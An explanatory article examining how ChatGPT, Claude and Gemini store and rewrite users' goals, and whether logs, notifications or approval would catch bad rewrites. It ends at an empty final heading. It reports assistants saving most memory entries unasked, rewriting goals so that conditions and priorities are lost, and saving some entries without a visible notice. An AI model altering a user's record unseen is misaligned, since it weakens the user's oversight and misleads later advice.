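# Edit logs, change notifications and user approval for the personal goals that AI assistants remember

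## How an assistant comes to hold a record of your goals, and how the record can change

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini keep written notes about the people who use them. The notes cover jobs, tastes, family and goals for the coming months, such as finishing a thesis or paying off a loan. A *stored goal* is the assistant's written record of something the user wants over weeks or longer, as distinct from a request that belongs to one chat. The assistants also revise their notes, often without being asked. A revision can keep a goal current, or it can change the goal into something the user never wanted. Companies could tell users about each change or ask them to approve it first. Whether either would let people catch the bad revisions depends a good deal on how the notes are created.

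### Why an assistant needs notes at all

A chat assistant runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that software using Claude therefore normally sends the whole conversation again with every new message. A developer can even make up Claude's earlier replies, and the model has no memory of its own to check them against. Both companies now offer to store the history on their own servers so that developers don't have to resend it, but the model still works from the text, and OpenAI still bills the earlier text as input each time.

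Within one chat, this works until the conversation outgrows the context window, the most text a model can handle in a single request. Between chats, nothing carries over by itself. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), which presents a test of long-term memory for personalised assistants, lists goals, preferences and corrections among the things that disappear unless someone reintroduces them. So the software stores some text about the user and adds it to the model's input when a new chat begins.

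People outside OpenAI have worked out roughly where that text goes. Johann Rehberger, in Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, located ChatGPT's saved memories in the system prompt, the block of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. (A *saved memory* is a stored item, such as one sentence about the user, that the user can edit or delete by itself.) The software was also adding a second block, a summary of past chats, to each new chat. The software developer Simon Willison noticed its effect when he uploaded a photo of his dog and asked ChatGPT to put her in a pelican costume. The picture came back with a large sign for Half Moon Bay, where he lives, and ChatGPT explained that he had mentioned the place before. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, also got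 ChatGPT to print the summary, which mentioned the town.

Stored text can have serious effects on how an assistant behaves. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on assistants that carry information from one session to the next, describes some of them. A stored preference can silently determine the settings an assistant uses for a tool, and a months-old summary can override fresh evidence.

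### Who writes the notes

Users write some of the recorded goals themselves. ChatGPT has a settings field for custom instructions, where users can enter a goal in the exact words they want the assistant to have. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes these instructions from memory and describes them as direct guidance from the user on what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond.

The assistant writes other entries during a chat. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory, it told users in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) that they could ask ChatGPT to remember something or "let it pick up details itself". Willison (2024), in a short post of the same title about the announcement, quoted the instruction behind this. The model addresses a message to a tool named "bio", and the contents appear in future conversations. Claude has worked in a similar way since August 2026. Anthropic's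 *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who mentions that a project deadline has moved to September. The next chat uses the new date, though the user never said "remember this".

Another method is *background synthesis*, the automatic rewriting of memory from many past chats, outside any conversation. OpenAI calls its version "dreaming", and OpenAI's *Dreaming* presents it as a remedy for saved memories that go out of date. The older of Anthropic's two memory systems updates its synthesis every 24 hours, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes that system as still available on Enterprise plans. Users usually see a *memory summary*, a readable overview of what the assistant has learned about them, which may leave out part of what the assistant uses. A system can also combine methods. OpenAI's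 *Context Engineering for Personalization*, a guide for developers who build their own assistants, has the software take notes during a session and consolidate them afterwards.

The instructions for the rewriting strongly affect what the record keeps. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an experiment on an assistant with a text memory, prints its nightly prompt in full. The model is to keep what came up more than once and what was emotional, surprising or new. It may let one-off details fade if they never came back. Where something has changed, it should keep the newer version and note the change. The prompt also includes the instruction "Keep the gist. Exact wording can go." Companies' prompts may differ from this experimental one. Rules like these work for most of what people tell an assistant, but they suit goals rather badly, because people tend to state the conditions on a goal once, at the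 start, and then ask many questions about the goal itself. A rule that favours repetition will therefore keep the topic and lose the conditions.

### A marathon in two rewrites

In this invented example, a user tells an assistant in March, "I want to run a marathon in October, but only if my knee holds up, and time with my kids comes first." The assistant stores this as "Training for an October marathon; has a knee injury; values family". Over the following weeks, the user asks about shoes, pacing and what to eat before a long run. Background synthesis then shortens the record to "Committed marathon runner managing a knee injury".

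The first rewrite changes the user's meaning, although every item in it has some basis in what the user said. The user made the marathon conditional on the knee, but the record lists them as two separate facts. It also records an injury where the user had only expressed a worry. The user said family "comes first", meaning that it should take priority when goals conflict. The record replaces this with "values family", which leaves out the priority and would be true of nearly everyone.

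The second rewrite removes the mentions of October and the children, and changes a plan for one race into a description of a person. It still mentions the knee, but as something to manage while running, whereas in March it was a reason to stop.

Suppose that in August the user writes that their knee has been sore since Sunday and that their next long run falls on the day of their daughter's swimming gala, and asks what to do. If the assistant could see the March sentence, it would have grounds to suggest skipping the run, going to the gala and thinking again about October. Working from the last version of the record, it would naturally suggest icing the knee, replacing a midweek run with cycling, and starting the long run at five in the morning to finish before the gala. The user may not notice anything wrong with this advice, because it is decent advice for a committed marathon runner.

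Models rely on such records when they answer. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, gave three language models either a correct memory or a distorted one and kept everything else the same. The distorted memory raised the rate of failed answers by 84 to 93 percentage points. Liu and Zhao supplied the memory directly, so their tests measure the damage when a bad record is used, but not how often that happens.

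### Kinds of distortion

The marathon record shows most of the ways a rewrite can spoil a goal. The remarks below about the gym and the sister are also invented, and they illustrate the remaining ways.

| Distortion | The user's words | The record | Effect on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | "only if my knee holds up" | "managing a knee injury" | Pain leads to treatment tips, never to calling off the race |
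| Lost priority | "time with my kids comes first" | "values family", later nothing | Training wins when dates clash |
| Wish turned into a trait | "I want to run a marathon in October" | "Committed marathon runner" | After October, the assistant proposes a spring race |
| Passing remark made permanent | "I can't face the gym this week" | "Dislikes strength training" | Plans omit exercises that might help the knee |
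| Changed reason | "My sister asked me to run it with her" | "Running a marathon to lose weight" | The assistant suggests a diet, and a different race if the date is awkward |

Similar changes also occur outside invented examples. Liu and Zhao audited 400 unedited memory entries that language models had written from two public sets of test conversations. In one conversation, a woman *aspires* to establish a sports academy and, separately, has a supportive social network. In the stored entry, she is "actively building" the academy and the network supports that effort. Across the two sets, 17 to 21 percent of the entries lacked support in the earlier conversation, even after a wider search for evidence. Language models made most of these judgements, though Liu and Zhao report 96 percent agreement when people reviewed a sample. The entries cover many kinds of personal facts as well as goals,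 so these figures don't estimate how often stored goals are wrong.

Repeated rewriting appears to make records less accurate. Liu and Zhao followed records through successive rewrites and counted how many had shifted between planned, uncertain and done. With Google's Gemma model, the share rose from 15.8 percent at the first writing to 78.1 percent by the fourth round, and with Alibaba's Qwen from 12.0 to 92.6 percent. They call the trend descriptive because other conditions also varied between rounds. The trend fits a warning in *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), a survey of memory methods, that merging entries can lose the "conditions that later tasks need".

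Real summaries can have merit, too. Willison's summary described him as "an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans", based on chats that ranged from migration patterns to pelican jokes. He protested that he had other interests. But although he disliked the whole feature, he conceded that the model showed "quite good taste" in what it made of his history.

### When a change is right

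A *distorting rewrite* is an edit to a stored goal that the user would reject as not what they want if they saw the old wording, the new wording and the consequences of each. The definition includes consequences because hardly anyone would object to "values family" until they saw the resulting training plan for the day of the gala. A *legitimate update* is an edit to a stored goal that follows a real change in the user's aims or circumstances.

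This makes the user the judge of the record, while the standard in *Memory Is a Derivation* is whether the conversation supports it. The two standards will usually give the same result, but a user might accept a guess that goes beyond anything they said, or reject a summary whose every word came from their own chats.

An assistant's memory has to change to stay useful, because people's circumstances change and people correct themselves or take things back. In OpenAI's example of a good update, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once July is over. Few users would want to be asked about a change like this.

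But Liu and Zhao give "turning a plan into an accomplished fact" as an example of how a memory goes wrong, and the Singapore edit does this. The edit is a legitimate update if the user went, but it is false if the trip fell through and the user never mentioned it. The wording is the same in both cases, and the calendar shows only that the date has passed.

The marathon record has the same problem. If by June a physiotherapist had drawn up a plan for running on the bad knee, the children had joined in the training, and the user had grown to love running and told the assistant all of this, "Committed marathon runner managing a knee injury" would be a fair summary. It would also be word for word the same as the distorted one. Whether the summary is fair depends on what happened between March and June, which the note leaves out in both cases.

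A check on the wording alone therefore cannot separate good changes from bad ones. A check against the full conversation could in principle do better, but the language models that Liu and Zhao used to screen entries still accepted 59 to 89 percent of the unsupported ones. The argument for involving users is that they know more about their own goals than any transcript contains.

### Logs, notices and approval

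An *edit log* records what changed in the assistant's memory and when. A full log also shows the old wording, who or what made the change, and why. The marathon user who wonders about the five o'clock start could use a full log to look up the spring edits, find the March wording and restore it. But the log would not have prevented anything before then, and it helps only someone who already suspects a problem. If the log has dates but not the old wording, the user can learn when the record changed but has to reconstruct the old goal from their own memory. Ding and colleagues call rollback, the ability to return to an earlier state and undo what followed from the later one, "the rarest capability" in the systems they surveyed.

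A *change notification* is a message that memory has changed, and the change takes effect whether or not the user responds. In September 2024, ChatGPT added a "Memory updated" label in the chat that leads to the list of memories. If a notification shows what changed and the user reads it, a bad rewrite can be repaired in minutes instead of months. Notifications work best for changes made during a chat. Background synthesis runs when the user may be asleep, so a notice of its edits has to arrive later, perhaps with a dozen changes in one batch.

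Under *per-change approval*, a change takes effect only after the user accepts it. The survey of memory methods mentions something close to this, "deferring until confirmation", as one way to handle new information that conflicts with old. It is the only one of these safeguards that can stop a distorting rewrite before it affects any advice. It also delays accurate updates until the user answers. If the physiotherapist clears the knee but the user hasn't read the approval request, the assistant keeps planning around an injury that has healed.

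Approval also depends on what the user can compare. At the second marathon rewrite, the request would show "Training for an October marathon; has a knee injury; values family" beside "Committed marathon runner managing a knee injury", but not the sentence from March. A user who had approved the first change without much thought, as most people probably would, would be judging the second against a version that had already lost the condition and the ranking. One remedy is to keep a *source quote*, the user's original words, beside the stored goal, so that the user can check each new wording against what they first said.

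## What the product documents say about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offered a settings screen where at least some users could read and correct what the assistant had stored about them. The companies have published far less about how users find out that the assistant has changed something by itself. OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages and Google's privacy pages describe no step where the user approves a change to an ordinary goal before it takes effect.

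### The three products side by side

Memory features change every few months, so the date of each document matters. OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT's memory dates from October 2026, and Anthropic's page on Claude's from the end of August. The main document for Gemini is Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), which comes with a long FAQ that Google updated on 26 October. News outlets reported on Google's new memory summary two weeks later. The privacy pages leave out some details that appear in news articles from November 2026, notably Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*, TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* and India TV News' *Google Gemini gets new Memory Summary tool*.

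Help pages are good evidence that a control exists but much weaker evidence that one doesn't, because a company can show users a message without writing about it, or show it only to some accounts. OpenAI warns that its memory controls vary by plan, region, platform and workspace, and that a given account may lack a setting the page describes. "None described" in the table therefore means only that the feature doesn't appear in the documents. The companies also don't state on these pages how often their assistants rewrite a goal, or how often the rewrite is wrong.

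| Question | ChatGPT (October 2026) | Claude (August 2026) | Gemini (October and November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes to memory? | The user, through requests and corrections; ChatGPT, during chats and by background synthesis | The user, through requests and edits; Claude, during chats | The user, through saved instructions and edits; Gemini, from past chats |
| Does the user get a notice of a change? | A "Memory updated" label from 2024 for saved memories; none described for the newer system | Only for sensitive topics, once the user has turned them on | None described |
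| Does a change need approval? | None described | None described; the user can decline a sensitive item after Claude has saved it | None described |
| Can the user see or restore old wording? | "Version history" for saved memories on some accounts, without further explanation; none described for the memory summary | None described | A dated history of changes; unclear whether it shows or restores old wording |
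| How does the user make an edit? | Type a correction, highlight text and correct it, edit a saved memory, or tell ChatGPT in a chat | Open a topic and edit or delete it, or tell Claude in a chat | Rewrite or delete lines and save, or type a request |
| Is the visible record complete? | No; the summary can omit details | Yes for memory, according to Anthropic, though Claude can also search past chats | No claim of completeness |

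### Why OpenAI moved to automatic updating

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved memories, and OpenAI added the "Memory updated" label in September. In April 2025, OpenAI added the first version of dreaming, its background synthesis, which ran alongside the list. In June 2026, OpenAI began to replace this combination with a system built on dreaming, first for paying users in the United States, with free users and other countries to follow.

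OpenAI said it made the move because the older design had problems with staleness, correctness and scale. ChatGPT added to the list of saved memories only during a conversation, and only after a strong cue such as "remember". OpenAI compares the result to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. It also says that saved memories eventually become "incorrect or irrelevant". In its example, a user who once asked for dinner recommendations in Singapore asks, long after going home, for takeaway that is still open. Because of the stale memory, ChatGPT says it is about 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and suggests McDonald's. With the new system, ChatGPT bases its answer on the user's home in Portola Valley.

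OpenAI says it can now offer dreaming to free users because it has cut the computing power needed to serve them by a factor of about five.

The takeaway example is good evidence that the notes need maintenance, which few users would do by hand. But the error in it is unusually easy to catch. A person in California who gets directions to a prata shop in Changi will notice the mistake at once, whereas the marathon user's five o'clock start looked like ordinary training advice. OpenAI's argument also doesn't require the updates to be invisible. The system could correct the Singapore entry overnight and list the correction for the user to see in the morning.

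Another OpenAI demonstration shows why a user might want such a list. OpenAI describes an imaginary traveller who prefers hotels with strong air conditioning and likes a quiet dinner better than a crowded bar. In the sample conversation, ChatGPT tells the traveller that "the hard gate is still AC" when choosing a hotel and that "your requirement is unusually strict". It also advises against Singapore's hawker centres on the first night because they "dislike cramped solo seating". These preferences are noticeably firmer than those in OpenAI's description. OpenAI doesn't print the stored text or the conversations behind it, so a reader can't tell whether the traveller expressed these firmer preferences in an earlier chat or the stored text overstated them, and without the original words the traveller couldn't tell either.

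### What ChatGPT's users can inspect

ChatGPT has two memory systems, a newer one that OpenAI calls "improved memory" and an older one it calls "legacy saved memories". Some users can switch between them in settings. The control closest to an edit log is "version history", which belongs to the older system. OpenAI lists it among the features that saved memories can have, depending on plan and platform, along with search, sorting and automatic prioritisation, but doesn't explain what a version contains. Users may well be able to open and restore earlier versions, as in most software with a version history, but the help page doesn't confirm this.

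So the documented history covers the part of memory where it is probably less needed. OpenAI's mid-2026 help page, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, said that ChatGPT keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, while details from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what is helpful to remember. OpenAI advised people to use saved memories for anything they always wanted ChatGPT to keep in mind. OpenAI's October page mentions no history for the newer system, which "continually updates" its picture of the user.

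ChatGPT gives the user a memory summary, which OpenAI says may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. A user training for a marathon could therefore read the summary, find nothing objectionable about running, and still receive advice that depends on an omitted detail. OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT for more about any area of interest. This may well turn up something useful, but ChatGPT also writes that answer, and the user has no complete record to compare it with.

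The user can correct the summary by typing a correction into a text field, or by highlighting a passage and saying what is wrong with it. The user can also choose "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but doesn't delete the original chat, file or email. If the marathon user chose it for "Committed marathon runner", ChatGPT should bring up running less. Nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that this would restore the condition about the knee, so a user who still wants to run the race on that condition would need to write it in.

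Fully deleting a fact takes more work, because it can sit in the summary, a saved memory, an archived chat, an uploaded file and a connected email account. OpenAI tells users to go through all of these. It also says that after a user turns memory off and on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats that remain in the history. Background synthesis also keeps drawing on past chats, and OpenAI doesn't say whether a typed correction takes priority over them when the system next updates its summary. If the correction doesn't take priority, the same distortion could come back.

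The most useful tool for tracing a bad piece of advice is probably the Sources list, which may appear under a response when ChatGPT has used personal context. It can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and emails, and the user can open many of them. If the advice about icing the knee came with a link to the chat from March, the user could click it to reread what they wrote. OpenAI cautions that Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response. Because the list appears only when ChatGPT uses stored information, a user can discover a bad rewrite through it only after the rewrite has begun to affect the answers.

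OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, but its documents don't describe a way for users to see them. A similar log that let users view their own deleted memories would be a step towards an undo function.

### Claude's separate topics

Anthropic moved in nearly the opposite direction at almost the same time. Its *Release notes* (2026) date Claude's first memory summary to 11 September 2025, for Team plans. Enterprise customers got it a week later, Max subscribers on 23 October, with Pro subscribers to follow over the next two weeks, and free users on 2 March 2026. On 10 July 2026, Anthropic replaced the daily summary with "individual, categorized entries" that Claude reads and updates during conversations. Claude had therefore worked this way for some weeks before the August announcement about a project deadline that moves to September. The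 new features on 25 August were a list of editable topics, a setting for sensitive subjects, and a memory shared with Claude Cowork, a tool for handing Claude longer tasks.

OpenAI committed in June to a broad summary that a background process rewrites, while Anthropic replaced a similar summary with separate notes in July. Claude's memory changes are therefore easier to supervise in principle, because the user is at the screen when they happen.

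Discrete notes are also easier to inspect. Anthropic describes the topics as short files that users can read, edit or delete one at a time. On its help page, Anthropic promises that users can "see exactly what Claude remembers", with everything listed under Topics. Neither OpenAI nor Google makes as strong a claim. Anthropic's claim covers only memory, though, and the list of topics doesn't include everything that can affect an answer. Claude can also search past chats on paid plans, and each project, a separate workspace for related chats, has its own memory and summary.

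The chat search may help with a stored goal. If the marathon user asks what they said about the race in the spring, Claude can look for the conversation and cite it with a link to the original chat. This is close to a source quote, but the user has to think to ask, and it stops working once the chat is deleted. Under the new system, deleting a chat does not delete the memory entries that came from it. (Under the older one, Claude's synthesis dropped the deleted conversation.) Someone who clears out old chats could easily be left with the entry "Committed marathon runner" and no record of what they said.

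Anthropic describes change notifications only for sensitive subjects. By default, Claude doesn't store information about health, religious beliefs, politics and similar matters. The first time it doesn't save something for this reason, a notice in the chat lets the user allow it to save such information. If the user does, a notice appears above the message box each time Claude saves something sensitive, so that the user can review it.

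This affects goals because the conditions people put on them often involve sensitive subjects. One example is the condition "only if my knee holds up" on the October marathon. Anthropic's example of a sensitive memory is a gluten allergy, so a bad knee probably counts as well. With the default setting, Claude could store the marathon as an ordinary topic and leave out the knee. The condition would then be lost because of a privacy rule, even if Claude summarised the chat well. The notice about declined memories appears only once, so the user might have seen it months earlier, in a chat about hay fever. Something similar could happen to a person whose goal is permanent residence in a new country, because Claude never saves immigration status, even on request. In that case, Anthropic says, Claude tells the user that it can't save the information.

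A user who does turn sensitive topics on gets a notice they can decline, but this isn't approval, because Claude has already saved the item when the notice appears. Declining may also delete more than the user intends, since Anthropic writes that Claude then removes "any sensitive items already saved to memory". Taken literally, this means that someone who declines because they had only voiced a worry and Claude saved "has a knee injury" could lose every health note in the account. Opening the topic and correcting the sentence looks safer.

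Older versions of Claude's phone app can't display the notice, and on those versions Claude doesn't save the sensitive topic. In effect, Anthropic allows the change to memory only if the user can see that it happened. No other rule of this kind appears in the three companies' documents, and in principle it could apply to ordinary goals as well.

### What Anthropic's audit log leaves out

In the part of its help page written for owners of Team and Enterprise accounts, Anthropic states that "Individual member memory edits aren't logged." This sentence is about audit logs, which let an organisation's administrators check later who did what, so it doesn't settle whether Claude keeps a history of changes. Anthropic's audit log records when an owner turns memory on or off for the whole organisation, but not when an employee opens a topic and rewrites it. Anthropic also applies its usual logging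 of access to conversations to memory entries.

That is arguably good for the employee, whose manager should not be able to read a history of their marathon plans. It also leaves unclear whether users can see earlier versions of their own topics. Anthropic's description of user controls covers reading, editing, deleting, pausing and resetting, but mentions no history or way to restore old wording. A reset is permanent. Anthropic's documents therefore describe neither a notice when Claude changes an ordinary goal nor a log of the change.

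Anthropic gave users one chance to compare Claude's old memory with the new one, when it moved them from the daily summary to separate entries. It acknowledged that users might think Claude had forgotten something. Until 9 September 2026, they could export the old memory, paste it into a chat and highlight the part that seemed to be missing. To find a loss this way, users had to suspect it, export the text in time and compare the two versions by eye.

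People who want a longer history can make one themselves. Claude's data exports include all memory data, and Anthropic also has an experimental tool for exporting memory as a backup. A user who saved a copy each month could compare two copies in any program that produces a *diff*, which shows the old and new wording together and marks additions and deletions. Few people will do this for a fitness goal, but it would let them see what changed without relying on Anthropic to report it.

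### Gemini's summary and its history

Gemini's memory also began as a list that users filled in themselves, called Saved Info, which Google introduced in late 2024. On 13 August 2025, Google began to let Gemini learn from past chats automatically, according to Android Central's *Gemini app's 'personal context' uses your old chats for future, personalized answers*. Users can add, edit or delete saved items, such as "Remember that I don't own a car", one by one, according to Google's undated help page *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Google now calls these items "Instructions for Gemini" in most places and keeps them until the user deletes them. The automatic memory, by contrast, consists of what Google calls "personalised insights", which Gemini generates from past chats. Google doesn't say how often it regenerates them.

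Until the autumn of 2026, it was hard to see what Gemini had inferred about a user. Its memory summary now sorts what it has learned into categories such as work and interests, and users can open the summary in settings or ask, "What do you know about me?" According to Engadget, a pen icon lets users rewrite or delete any line, as in a shared document, and a text box accepts requests for changes in plain language. TechRadar adds that Gemini asks follow-up questions if a request is unclear. TechRadar's writer needed these controls immediately because the summary had mistaken some of the writer's experiments with Gemini for real interests.

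Google says that Gemini, with memory on, may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise its answers, and it suggests a temporary chat for anything the user doesn't want used this way. Gemini is therefore more likely than Claude is by default to record that the marathon user's goal depends on their knee. People who want their goals recorded in full may prefer this, though those who worry about their privacy may prefer Claude's rule.

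Gemini's Memory history is the feature most relevant to rewrites, and reporters describe it slightly differently. According to Engadget, Gemini saves a history of "these changes and when they were made", referring to the changes the user has just made in the summary. TechRadar describes an option that shows when information was added or modified. India TV News goes further and says that users can see what information has been added or edited over time.

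The differences are small, but they affect two practical questions: whose edits the history covers, and whether it shows the old wording or only dates. If it lists only the user's own edits, the marathon user will find nothing in it about the spring rewrites, since they never edited the summary themselves. TechRadar's and India TV News' wording would naturally cover Gemini's edits too, though neither outlet says so explicitly. India TV News' phrase could describe a history that shows the old wording or one that shows only dates. It is also unclear whether a user can restore an earlier version.

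Engadget reports that Gemini generates the list after the user opens the memory summary. Engadget's writer got bullet points, while TechRadar's got paragraphs. If Gemini rewrites the text on each visit, the wording could change between visits even when the stored information has not. A user comparing two versions would have trouble telling whether their stored goals had changed or only the wording. Neither article makes clear how this works.

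The sources also disagree about who can use the feature. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reports that it is officially limited to adults in the United States with a paid Google AI plan. But Android Authority, which published the article, found the summary working on a free account outside the country, in desktop and mobile browsers but not in Gemini's mobile app. Geekweek's Polish article *Sztuczna inteligencja zdradza, co o tobie wie. Teraz możesz edytować jej pamięć* interprets Google's rules as excluding the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria, and requiring a paid plan only in the United States, which would explain this access. If so, a free account in India would qualify, and India TV News mentions an Indian site that got access with one. All users need a personal account with both chat saving and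 memory turned on.

If Geekweek is right about the exclusions, people in the European Union cannot yet use the memory summary, which Google names as one place where eligible users can correct their personal data, even though European data protection law gives them a right to have inaccurate data corrected. They can still send Google a request through its help centre, but that is a slow way to fix a training plan that leaves out a knee problem.

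### Where the companies do ask first

This evidence supports the provisional finding that none of the three companies documents an approval step before an ordinary stored goal changes. The support is stronger for ChatGPT and Claude, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages describe each memory control individually. For Gemini, the finding rests on privacy pages and press accounts. Google's help centre also has an article called "View & manage your memory summary in Gemini Apps", the kind of detailed how-to page that would be most likely to describe an approval step if one existed.

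Several controls come close to letting users approve each memory before it is saved. Gemini asks follow-up questions to make sure it has understood an edit, but the user has to start the edit. Anthropic's notice for sensitive topics lets a user reject an item, but only after it has been saved. Google says that its legal basis for Gemini's memory in the European Union and the United Kingdom is the user's consent, which the user can withdraw at any time. That consent covers the feature as a whole, so a user who gave it in January has not seen or approved what Gemini writes about their marathon in May.

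At least two of the companies, Google and Anthropic, let users approve actions that an assistant takes in the outside world, so a general reluctance to ask doesn't explain the missing approval step. Before Gemini takes certain actions, Google lets users choose between "Don't allow", "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow". Since November 2025, users of Anthropic's browser extension have been able to approve Claude's plan for a task and then let it continue within the approved limits.

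Drawing the line there makes some sense, because a purchase or a sent email can be hard to undo, while a user can correct a memory summary in seconds. But if the product doesn't announce the change or show the old wording, the user has to spot the change and remember what the summary used to say. A mistaken change to memory may also do more damage than a single mistaken action, because it affects every later answer about the goal.

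The companies tell users more about when an assistant uses memory than about when that memory changes. ChatGPT has its Sources list, Claude cites past chats, and Gemini has shown a "Your saved info" label under answers that draw on saved items, although Google admits that the label sometimes appears by mistake. These displays are useful, but a user who sees that an answer relied on a stored marathon goal can't tell from them whether the goal's wording has changed since March.

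For now, the safest place for a goal is probably a field that the user writes and the assistant doesn't revise. ChatGPT's custom instructions and Gemini's saved instructions both work this way. The marathon user could paste in the sentence from March that mentions the knee and the children. Claude's topics offer less protection, because the user can add the same sentence to one, but Anthropic describes no way to lock it against Claude's later updates. The user has to keep a fixed record current, which is the problem OpenAI set out to solve with dreaming.

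## What real accounts and interviews show

Help pages describe what ChatGPT can store, but not what it stores in practice. To find out, two groups of researchers asked users to download and donate their ChatGPT histories. In both collections, ChatGPT wrote roughly 95 percent of the memory entries without an explicit request. Neither group measured how often an entry distorted a goal, but interviews suggest that many users would have trouble noticing such a distortion.

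### Who starts a memory update

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each participant had held at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and used it actively for at least 90 days. Participants got their records by using their right under European data protection law to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The records showed each use of "bio", the tool ChatGPT used to save memories, so the researchers could match every entry to the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 entries, from 65 of the 80 participants.

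To decide whether the user had asked for an entry, they searched that message for wording such as "remember", "note that", "save", "add to memory" and "forget". They found such wording in 84 cases, or 4 percent, and classed the other 96 percent as entries that ChatGPT had made without being asked.

This test can mistake an ordinary message for a memory request because it contains a trigger word, as in "How should I store potatoes?" It can also miss a request that uses none of the listed words, such as "From now on, assume I'm training for October." The trigger words that Dash and colleagues give as examples are all English, but 30 of the 65 users with entries wrote mostly in other languages.

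A larger study from September, Zaman and Hoque's *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), used a more careful version of the test. It focused mainly on health privacy and covered 7,051 memory entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Zaman and Hoque compiled trigger phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and accepted near matches to allow for typos. They set the matching threshold by checking 200 messages by hand, because a looser setting misclassified questions like "do you remember the news?" as commands. By this test, 95.36 percent of the entries were automatic.

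The two datasets almost certainly don't overlap, although neither paper reports checking. All but three participants in the first study lived in the United States or Europe. Zaman and Hoque used data from people in four countries outside those regions, who had signed up through a different website, Clickworker.

Both studies would miss requests in unexpected wording, so they could share an error. But even if the searches had missed two requests for every one they found, ChatGPT would still have written at least 86 percent of the entries without being asked.

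Users may still want entries they didn't ask for. Someone who mentions an October marathon while asking for a training plan may be glad not to have to repeat it. But the result shows that if users had been asked to approve each change, nearly all the requests would have concerned entries they hadn't thought about until the request appeared. There might not have been many requests. The first study's 65 users had an average of about 32 entries each over their whole history, and the second study's users about 9, though Zaman and Hoque may have counted several entries from one conversation as one. Some users will have had far more.

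ChatGPT may also have notified people when it saved these entries, but the donated files don't record whether it displayed the "Memory updated" label. Zaman and Hoque therefore tried the feature themselves and found that the label didn't appear every time ChatGPT saved something. They don't report how many times they tried or how often the label was missing. But if ChatGPT saves some entries without showing the label, users who don't see it can't assume that nothing has changed.

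### What the entries contain

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the entries by the mental states they described, and checked a sample by hand. They found psychological information in 52 percent of the entries. By far the most common kind was what they call "desires", which appeared in 73 percent of the psychological entries, or about 38 percent of all entries. Nearly every participant with any entries had at least one.

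This is the closest either study comes to counting stored goals, but it is a rough measure because the category covers preferences and wishes as well as aspirations and goals. "Prefers short answers" would count the same as "Wants to run a marathon in October". A separate category for intentions, meaning commitments to do something, accounts for another 16 percent of the psychological entries. The boundary between the two categories is blurry, since the example given of an intention, "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation", could also be a goal.

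As their main result on accuracy, Dash and colleagues report that 84 percent of memories are directly grounded in what the user said. This figure is the average share of the words in an entry that also occur somewhere in the user's history, which includes ChatGPT's own earlier memory entries. It doesn't mean that 84 entries in 100 were right. The average overlap was 63 percent when the researchers compared entries with all the user's messages up to that point in the conversation, and 47 percent when they compared entries only with the message that triggered them.

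Word overlap can't detect a missing condition. If ChatGPT had stored the marathon user's March sentence as "Wants to run a marathon in October", the memory would score almost perfectly, because nearly every word in it came from the user. Omitting the words about the knee and the children wouldn't lower the score.

Counting earlier memories as evidence causes a different problem. If ChatGPT had already stored the mistaken memory "has a knee injury", that entry would count as evidence for a later one that said "managing a knee injury", so the second mistake would appear to be supported.

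Dash and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to judge whether each entry followed from the user's history, which again included earlier memories. It rated 77 percent as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logical inferences, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. Two of the researchers rated 50 entries and agreed with the model about 94 percent of the time. Some entries received low ratings because their information came from an uploaded file that GPT-4o couldn't see.

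The last two groups add up to 9 percent, which is lower than the share of unsupported entries that Liu and Zhao found. The two results aren't comparable, though, because Liu and Zhao looked for evidence in the conversation. A judge that checks only whether an entry follows from the history will also tend to pass entries that leave something out.

In one case with a middling rating, a participant asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy throughout the day, and ChatGPT recorded that he "wants to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet". GPT-4o called this a logical inference, which seems fair, but ChatGPT had turned a request for meal ideas into a personal goal and could treat it as one in later chats. In another, a participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." This is probably true, though it would be wrong if the music was for a nephew's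 birthday.

Zaman and Hoque argue that ChatGPT's memory turns temporary symptoms into permanent traits. Their examples, whose personal details they disguised using a language model, include an entry about a persistent dry cough. But their counts give little support to a general pattern. Symptoms and physical complaints made up 16 percent of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4 percent of those in memory. They rated 3.62 percent of conversations and 3.63 percent of memory entries as a high or extreme privacy risk. ChatGPT may well have recorded some passing symptoms as chronic conditions, but it seems to have left most of them out of memory.

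### The missing measurement

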